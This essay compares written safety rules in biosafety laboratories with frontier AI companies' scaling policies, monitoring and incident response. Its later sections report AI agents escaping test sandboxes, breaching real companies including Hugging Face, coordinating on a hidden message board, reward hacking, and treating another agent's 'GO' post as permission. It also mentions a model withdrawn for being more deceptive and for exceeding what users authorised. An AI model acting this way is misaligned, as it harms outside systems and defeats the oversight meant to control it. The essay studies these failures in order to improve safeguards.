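WHO cites a review that attributed most of the recent infections it covered to human factors and fewer to faulty equipment or ventilation. The human factors included missing or badly used protective equipment, a lack of written procedures, needle injuries, poor training, and risk assessments that people did badly or ignored. WHO reasonably treats this as a reason to invest in competence as well as buildings. But its manual relies on risk assessment, so bad or ignored assessments are a problem for its own approach. The people who classify infections may also, like air crash investigators, find it easier to spot a worker's mistake than a slow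 leak in a ventilation system.

Two incidents suggest that the levels do not reliably stop staff from moving live pathogens out of high containment in the belief that they are dead. In spring 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. The infection spread to seven other people, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Investigators suspected that staff had taken virus out of high containment after a treatment that failed to kill it. In June 2014, staff at a BSL-3 laboratory at the CDC sent anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. Some of the bacteria may have been alive. The CDC monitored dozens of workers for possible exposure, and none fell ill. Its own inquiry found that the main cause was the lack of an approved written plan for the study.

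In both cases, the laboratory that first held the agent had the right biosafety level. The danger arose when people moved the material to a lower-level room because they thought it was harmless. A rule requiring a test for survivors, with enough time for any survivors to grow, would have reduced the danger more than better ventilation. The current American manual includes a new appendix on how to kill agents and verify that they are dead.

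To get better data, NIH's draft also proposes a national centre that would collect and analyse anonymised reports of incidents and near misses. Institutions would also have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they do not have to send to NIH. This would help researchers and local residents, but people may report fewer small mishaps if anybody can read about them. NIH could reduce this risk by letting staff send near misses straight to the centre.

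### Safety officers in university laboratories

Rules that depend on judgement need someone to help people exercise it. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), the sociologists Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied how this works through fieldwork at an American university that was introducing a new safety management system for its laboratories. University laboratories are hard to regulate because professors run them with great independence, students come and go, and the experiments keep changing.

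Huising and Silbey found that nobody could make the laboratories conform perfectly to the rules. Some staff responsible for safety accepted this and managed the gap between the rules and actual practice. They talked openly about the gap, asked questions well beyond their official duties, gathered different people's accounts of a problem, and worked out practical compromises. Huising and Silbey call this "relational regulation" because it relies on their relationships with people across the university.

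If students keep leaving waste in the wrong container, an officer who only inspects will record a violation each month. One who also talks to the students may learn that the correct container is two rooms away, and can persuade the building manager to move it. The rule stays the same but becomes easy to follow. This is close to the remedy for a situational violation.

In a later study of university laboratories, Huising compared two groups of safety professionals. One group did menial chores in the laboratories, while the other handed such work to less senior staff. Researchers were more willing to follow the advice of the group that did the chores. Regular visits presumably gave these professionals a better idea of how the laboratories worked and researchers more reason to trust them.

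This fieldwork makes a good case that an officer's judgement can strengthen a rule. It has the usual limits of ethnography, though, and it describes people who were unusually good at the job. Compromises made by a less capable officer, or one afraid of an important professor, could be unrecorded exceptions. The British requirement that HSE agree before a laboratory downgrades a strain gives some protection against this, because HSE staff do not have to keep working with the professor.

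## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set safety rules for AI models that nobody had built yet, whereas a biosafety committee knows which germ a researcher wants to work with. The policy relies on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, certain safeguards must be in place. The trigger is a capability threshold, such as knowing enough biology to help somebody produce a dangerous weapon. A model past that threshold would need better protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief could use them to run a copy without any safeguards.

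### The defined levels and the blank ones

Anthropic called each package of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter package for more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

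Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes its October 2024 plans for ASL-3. Classifiers, separate models trained to spot dangerous content, would check users' messages and the model's answers. Slower monitoring would examine conversations afterwards. Staff would quickly repair the defences whenever someone found a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. Nobody could access the weights without a colleague's approval, and fake weights would act as bait for intruders. An inspector could check most of these measures, but almost nothing in ASL-4 was specific enough to check.

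Leaving the later levels blank was reasonable, since language models in 2023 did little more than chat, and detailed rules for their successors would probably have covered the wrong dangers. When nobody knows the answer, a rule can still help by telling people to stop, like the instruction to leave the pump off and call an engineer. Anthropic's policy did this with its promise to pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic had not worked out ASL-4 in time, it would have had to wait.

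But the promise had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting this misunderstanding.

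### What the policy got done

Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. It says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the policy's third version, describes how this worked in more detail. He had helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic. The classifiers affected many departments. Engineers had to keep them running cheaply as the products changed, customers wanted exemptions, and partners who offered the models on other platforms had to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks people with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal. Without that, he thinks, its models would be easier to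 jailbreak. The written rule seems to have given safety staff grounds to insist, much as the central-line precautions did for nurses.

This evidence comes from insiders and covers one company, and no one can know what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much effort. The policy's influence on others is easier to check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring developers to publish such frameworks.

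The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic build up its defences faster, but also made it focus on a few measures, such as limiting how much data could leave its computers, perhaps at the expense of many small, dull fixes. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing the model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had.

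In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to settle this. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered, and the amendment extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, which seems to understate it, because an employee with access has fewer defences to get past than anyone else. But the amendment did make the written standard match what the company was trying to do.

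According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A company can use a threshold to decide when to install a safeguard, but somebody still has to check that the safeguard is working.

### Tests that could not find the threshold

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, and that the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds and its staff could not tell whether the models had passed them.

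Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these results don't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about germs is much easier than helping a novice grow one. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

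Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Adopting the stricter standard despite this uncertainty resembles the British default of putting a germ in the higher hazard group when its classification is in doubt. This approach works well when the higher level is practical to implement, as ASL-3 was.

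The same uncertainty affected the threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in a new version of the policy.

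### Following the letter of the rule

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and found several breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The late tests probably did no harm. Weak testing could hide a dangerous ability, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not rush them. An outsider could easily see this as a company relaxing a rule it had just broken, but it may have been the right change, since the testers had used the extra three days to get better results.

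Karnofsky worries more generally that when staff think a safeguard is unreasonable, they will focus on meeting its wording instead of its purpose. He saw a different but equally unhelpful effect when the company began preparing for ASL-4, because the goals were so daunting that people could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

### Pressure on the risk assessment

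Nobody had fully defined the next levels, but staff understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The research organisation RAND has described a standard for stopping the most capable of these attackers, and says that meeting it is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could reach such protection within about two years only by pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. The company's leaders thought its models could well cross the relevant thresholds in that time.

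Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have meant halting the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A golden rule enforced by dismissal puts supervisors under similar pressure not to notice a breach.

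Karnofsky's account of the pressure is good evidence, though he had been arguing for the change for about a year. But the pressure does not by itself show that the consequence was wrong, because the old policy also left the company to assess itself. If teachers lose their jobs when their own pupils fail an exam, a school could abolish the pass mark, but it could also have somebody else mark the papers.

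### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment, unless the exception applies | No implied promise to pause |
| Safeguards specified in advance | For two levels beyond current abilities, though ASL-4 was never clear | For the next level only |
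| Protecting weights from states | A commitment by Anthropic, subject to the exception | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that risks are acceptable | One threshold, at which Anthropic pursues its published safety goals |

Anthropic's rewritten policy keeps some firm commitments. The company must maintain at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

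Two kinds of public document replace much of the rest. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and does not consider binding. One goal was to find more jailbreaks with its own methods than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough that outsiders could in principle check the result, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

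The other document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. It must estimate the overall risk and explain why the company went ahead. Because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause, Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest.

Anthropic must get external review only if a model is "highly capable" and the company has removed a significant amount from the public report. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. Karnofsky defends the late start because outside review is new and suitable reviewers are scarce. Many of the non-profit organisations that could do the reviews may also depend on donations from Anthropic's staff.

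Later versions have made smaller changes. In Version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request an external review and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to be current, since in mid-November the latest entry on the company's policy page was the August Risk Report.

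### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Anthropic's main defence is that one company cannot keep the risk low alone. If it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He expects that a company that paused without strong evidence of danger would look alarmist in the current political climate and encourage its rivals. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but says he can't specify those circumstances well enough to commit to a pause in advance.

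Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first. They feared that without the promise Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to prefer it to the alternatives they saw, which were pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and then using the exception. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and they object that it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

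The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. One reason Calvin gives is that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks.

A more basic criticism is that a promise isn't binding if whoever made it can rewrite it. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could not change its policy at will, because the rewrite took a year of hard work. This is a fair point, since rules work partly by being hard to change. But everyone who had to agree was inside the company or chosen by it. By contrast, a British laboratory that wants to move a weakened strain to a lower hazard group has to convince HSE, which gains nothing from the experiment.

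How much was lost in February 2026 depends on how binding the old promise was. It had an exception for competitors, and it depended on thresholds nobody could locate and safeguards nobody had defined. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But the old policy started from strong safeguards and made the company justify lowering them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. That reversal matters even if neither version was strictly binding, because whoever has to argue for a change usually has the harder job.

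Anthropic deserves some credit for openly changing the rule before breaking it, as Bourrier's American maintenance crews did with faulty procedures. But a crew at those plants could not approve its own correction.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading frameworks leave much the same decisions to the company. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A group of senior safety staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

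The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend a level of security for each "critical capability level". Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's new version is therefore closer to what Google had already published than to Anthropic's original promise. All three companies name in advance the abilities they will watch for. Each relies mainly on its own staff to judge whether a model has them and whether the safeguards are good enough.

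### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic now reaches its threshold for automated AI research if AI helps produce as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. The company must consider doublings in the rate of progress that it expects as well as those it observes.

METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's first report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

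The disagreement was over a very small difference. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

Alongside its review of the August report, METR published a wider study estimating that progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Defining the threshold as a number made it easier to discuss, but the available measurements were too imprecise to show whether Anthropic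 had crossed it.

Outsiders could not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. Unlike a vague threshold, this difficulty would remain even if the tests were perfect.

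On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that waiting for benchmark results would have meant deciding after the research had happened. But the forecasts behind the decision are not public, and the filing does not specify how much acceleration the company expects or when.

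The decision gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Under the old policy, declaring this threshold could have meant a long pause, so the company would have had a strong reason to wait for proof. Under the new policy, it made the declaration based on a forecast. But companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, which may explain the candour just as well. The declaration also requires much less of the company than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all its critical AI development and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

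Anthropic then slowed down anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next major model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

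A delay of at least six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It suggests that a company can hold back without having promised to, at least when its leaders want to. But outsiders could not have required the delay, and they cannot say whether January is late enough. Amodei now wants legislation to let regulators block the training of a model if they find the risk unacceptable, which would take the final decision away from the developer.

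## Day-to-day rules for training and testing frontier models

Capability thresholds apply to a few large decisions a year, but staff at an AI company make smaller ones every day, such as what a test may connect to or whether to wake someone over a strange log entry. OpenAI's written policy left out much of this daily work. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models, but internal ones only in some cases. Two months later, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove an attack on another company.

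### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, running programs and taking many steps without a person directing each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got onto the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to pass the test.

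OpenAI had several warnings. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, according to OpenAI's technical report, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the shared service crashed under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

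Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches went back to April.

### What the companies could have foreseen

A misconfigured test is an ordinary mistake, like a valve left open. Knowing that a hacking test should not connect to real companies' systems does not require a theory of advanced AI. A second person can check the settings before the test starts.

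Ordinary rules might also have prevented the July attack or cut it short. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that its customers' models run with, so that the test would show everything the model could do. That justifies removing a filter that blocks hacking, but not a monitor, because watching a model does not make it less able. OpenAI already monitored models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write as they work. This monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests.

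Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was probably an easy test, since OpenAI had by then studied the attack closely. An alert also doesn't stop anything unless somebody acts on it, as the 27 June alert showed.

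Another ordinary rule would be to check that the tasks are possible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators say that some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents were in much the same position as the steel erector whose harness had nothing to attach to, because they could not do the job within the rules. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

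Other causes were harder to foresee, and someone writing rules in April could hardly have listed them. The agents combined several previously unknown software flaws, in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. Agents from separate tests pooled their discoveries, divided up the work and took on one another's goals.

By July, however, people at OpenAI had already seen agents cooperating without permission. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters often look like freak accidents until investigators find that people knew about the hazard and the organisation did not act. In this respect, the July attack resembles Challenger more than a new kind of accident.

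### Four tasks and the rules that fit them

Gudela Grote's scheme, which matches the type of rule to the uncertainty of the situation, gives different answers for different parts of this work.

| Task | How well staff know the hazard | How fast feedback comes | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a test environment | Well for wrong settings, poorly for undiscovered software flaws | Seconds, if someone tries the barriers first | Action rules, plus a process rule for attacking the barriers regularly |
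| Launching a training run | Partly, since some bad habits are familiar and others new | Hours for some signs, weeks for others | Process rule, with a few action rules that nobody may waive |
| Probing a new ability | Poorly, because the purpose is to find out | Quickly for a score, slowly for what it means | Process rule for going further in steps, inside fixed outer limits |
| Responding to an anomaly | Very poorly at first | Unpredictable | Action rule to pause, then discretion to investigate |

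**Setting up a test environment.** An engineer can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox and cancel the test if the connection succeeds. This action rule is quick to follow and a colleague can check it, so it suits the kind of mistake Anthropic seems to have made. It would not have stopped the July attack, because the obvious routes to the internet were closed.

The company has to search for flaws that haven't been discovered yet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own barriers. It reports that the models found flaws including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. No checklist would have included these flaws, but a process rule requiring such attacks at regular intervals helped to find them.

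OpenAI has also replaced a judgement with an action rule. Before July, a job's internet access depended on what the job needed. Now, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains frontier models with no live internet access. Someone still has to implement such a rule correctly, though. On 20 September, after two months of security work, a wrong network setting let a model in training reach the live internet.

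**Launching a training run.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Developers have known for at least a decade that models learn to cheat to get high scores, which is called reward hacking, but they can't predict which form it will take. After the attack, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training that contributed to the model behind it, and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so. Some of these agents had faced accidentally impossible tasks, for example ones that needed a file the agent could not reach. The habits formed in May and June and caused the worst damage in July.

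A process rule suits these uncertainties because it can require staff to look for such habits at set points during a run. But one of OpenAI's proposals is rightly an action rule. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports the proposal that automated graders, the programs that award the scores, should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down its plan. Its scores would look better, while the monitors that rely on its reasoning would miss more. A researcher who broke the rule for one run would see only the better scores, so her experience would mislead her. Graders can still judge how a model did a task from its actions.

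A researcher probing a new ability needs freedom to choose tasks and methods, because nobody knows in advance what will bring out the ability. She needs less freedom over what the model can access and how long it runs unmonitored. OpenAI let some ExploitGym agents reason far more than any of its products allow, to find the upper limit of their skill. Misconduct rose with reasoning effort, so a sensible process rule would be to raise the effort in steps and check for forbidden behaviour at each step before continuing. The navy prepares a carrier's crew similarly, starting with single aircraft.

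Better rules would also produce better science. Agents that look up the answer have not shown that they can find a weakness themselves. In this case, most agents had the right answer days before the end but kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected OpenAI's grader to check how they had found it. The grader didn't check, so the extra attacks didn't raise their scores.

**Responding to an anomaly.** The staff on call on 27 June had to decide whether odd behaviour in a test was dangerous without enough information. OpenAI now expects staff responding to an alert of the highest severity to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means they pause the run even if they don't yet understand the danger, and they can use their judgement once it has stopped.

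In the next incident, in September, the monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家). Stopping one run by mistake causes little disruption, but stopping all of them causes much more, so a pause rule needs to specify how much to stop as well as when.

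Restarting should have a stricter rule than stopping, because people who want their work back press to restart. In July, OpenAI closed the escape routes it had found and restarted within two days, before its leaders understood why agents had been trying to get out. It now plans to settle who may approve a restart.

### Security as a condition of work

Right after the attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), issued on 18 August, adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Work involving Astra, its next major model, had to meet the strictest security requirements,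 and a significant number of those jobs were still on hold.

If a job can't run without a precaution, the quickest way back to research is to install it. This reverses one of the pressures that Rasmussen blamed for drift. The pressure then falls on whoever decides whether a job has met the requirements, as it did with Anthropic's thresholds.

The precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, so a company under pressure might be tempted to monitor only what it considers risky. OpenAI did that before July, and the tests that went wrong were ones it had not monitored.

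### Safety cases before training

In late September, OpenAI proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

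Under the September proposals, several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. An automatic pause helps when people are asleep or busy, though on 27 June people answered the alert and let the run continue.

Performance reviews for the managers in charge of a run would also cover its safety case and the response to any incident. This gives managers a reason to care about safety, but it may discourage reports of problems, as a target of zero injuries may. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving teams credit for problems they find and disclose themselves.

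Safety engineers doubt that AI companies understand safety cases, a method they are borrowing from other industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and to regulation that sets goals without prescribing methods. They object to a proposal to turn successful AI safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is meant to change with the system. They also criticise most AI safety cases for concentrating on release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, not because its test flights didn't crash.

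OpenAI's proposals only partly meet this criticism, because they cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case by stages because the stages affect one another. The July attack supports their warning, since the agents learned to cooperate in training and then did so during a test. A safety case covering either stage alone could have missed the danger.

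Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company has already decided. The Nimrod's safety case was an example. Giving several managers a veto would not prevent another such case if they all relied on the same unchecked document. A simple precaution would be to ask one reviewer to write the case against the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that OpenAI's proposals would be far better than current practice if implemented fully and honestly, but doesn't know whether they would be enough.

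### Outside evaluators

OpenAI asked METR and another independent organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May, the advice on 27 June or the handling of the crash, so OpenAI was left to study its managers' actions itself.

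OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the awkward facts about June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relied on the company's own report for its headline. But an outside investigator could have asked why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, and whether anyone had felt pressure to keep testing.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits that cover a company's internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to trust the company. Today's best practice reaches the lowest level, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each audit should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Some contributors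 work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain work from such audits, but the proposal addresses a real gap, since the companies mostly check themselves.

### The case for more fixed rules

Competition is one reason to want fixed rules that apply to every company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this argument in a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. OpenAI had paused its most capable models at a cost, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Common standards would let a company take precautions without losing ground to one that doesn't. The proposal does not specify who would enforce them. It suggests measuring how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that this measure is hard to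 compare between laboratories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

Fixed rules also help when feedback is slow or misleading, because staff can't learn from experience quickly enough to judge well. For example, ordinary users of a shared service may see nothing wrong for weeks while agents explore it.

The last reason is that some harm cannot be undone. A company can restart a training run that it stopped by mistake, but it cannot retrieve private data once agents have copied it to a public site, as some agents did in July.

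### The case for more discretion

Rules in this field go out of date within months. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal use of its models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Its technical report says the controls on its test environment reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but that understanding became outdated when the models improved.

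Staff also find failures that tests were not designed to detect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a model built for long tasks saw kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Managers can also use discretion to be stricter than the rules require. In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman described this as the normal course of business. OpenAI gave something up, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if it were falling behind.

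These are good arguments for revising rules quickly and for letting researchers choose their methods. They are less convincing for leaving the first response to whoever is on call, since OpenAI did that in June. Some rules also stay useful much longer than others. A list of forbidden connections may be obsolete after the next model, while "pause what you cannot explain" depends very little on what the model can do. OpenAI's requirement to test whether Astra behaved as intended before wider use inside the company falls between the two. The requirement can stay the same for years, but staff will have to keep rewriting the test.

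### When agents do the research

So far the rules have applied to researchers and engineers. As AI agents do more of the research, the rules have to work on the agents too, which changes several of the arguments about people.

Written instructions do seem to affect models. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym. The behaviour fell by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers' models have. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they don't show how much of the drop came from the instructions rather than the software.

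Even a large reduction may not be enough, because companies run so many agents. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking out. With 1,000 agents, the chance of at least one breakout is about 63%. If instructions make each agent 100 times less likely to break out, this falls to about 1%, but with 100,000 agents it is back at 63%. These figures assume the agents act independently. If one agent shares its discovery with the rest, as in July, a single failure can lead to hundreds more.

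Agents can also mistake another agent's message for permission. In one exchange that OpenAI quotes, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm outside systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents declined to take part at all. A human worker's permit is hard to forge because it carries a supervisor's signature. Agents need an equivalent, such as approvals that arrive only through a channel that other agents cannot write to.

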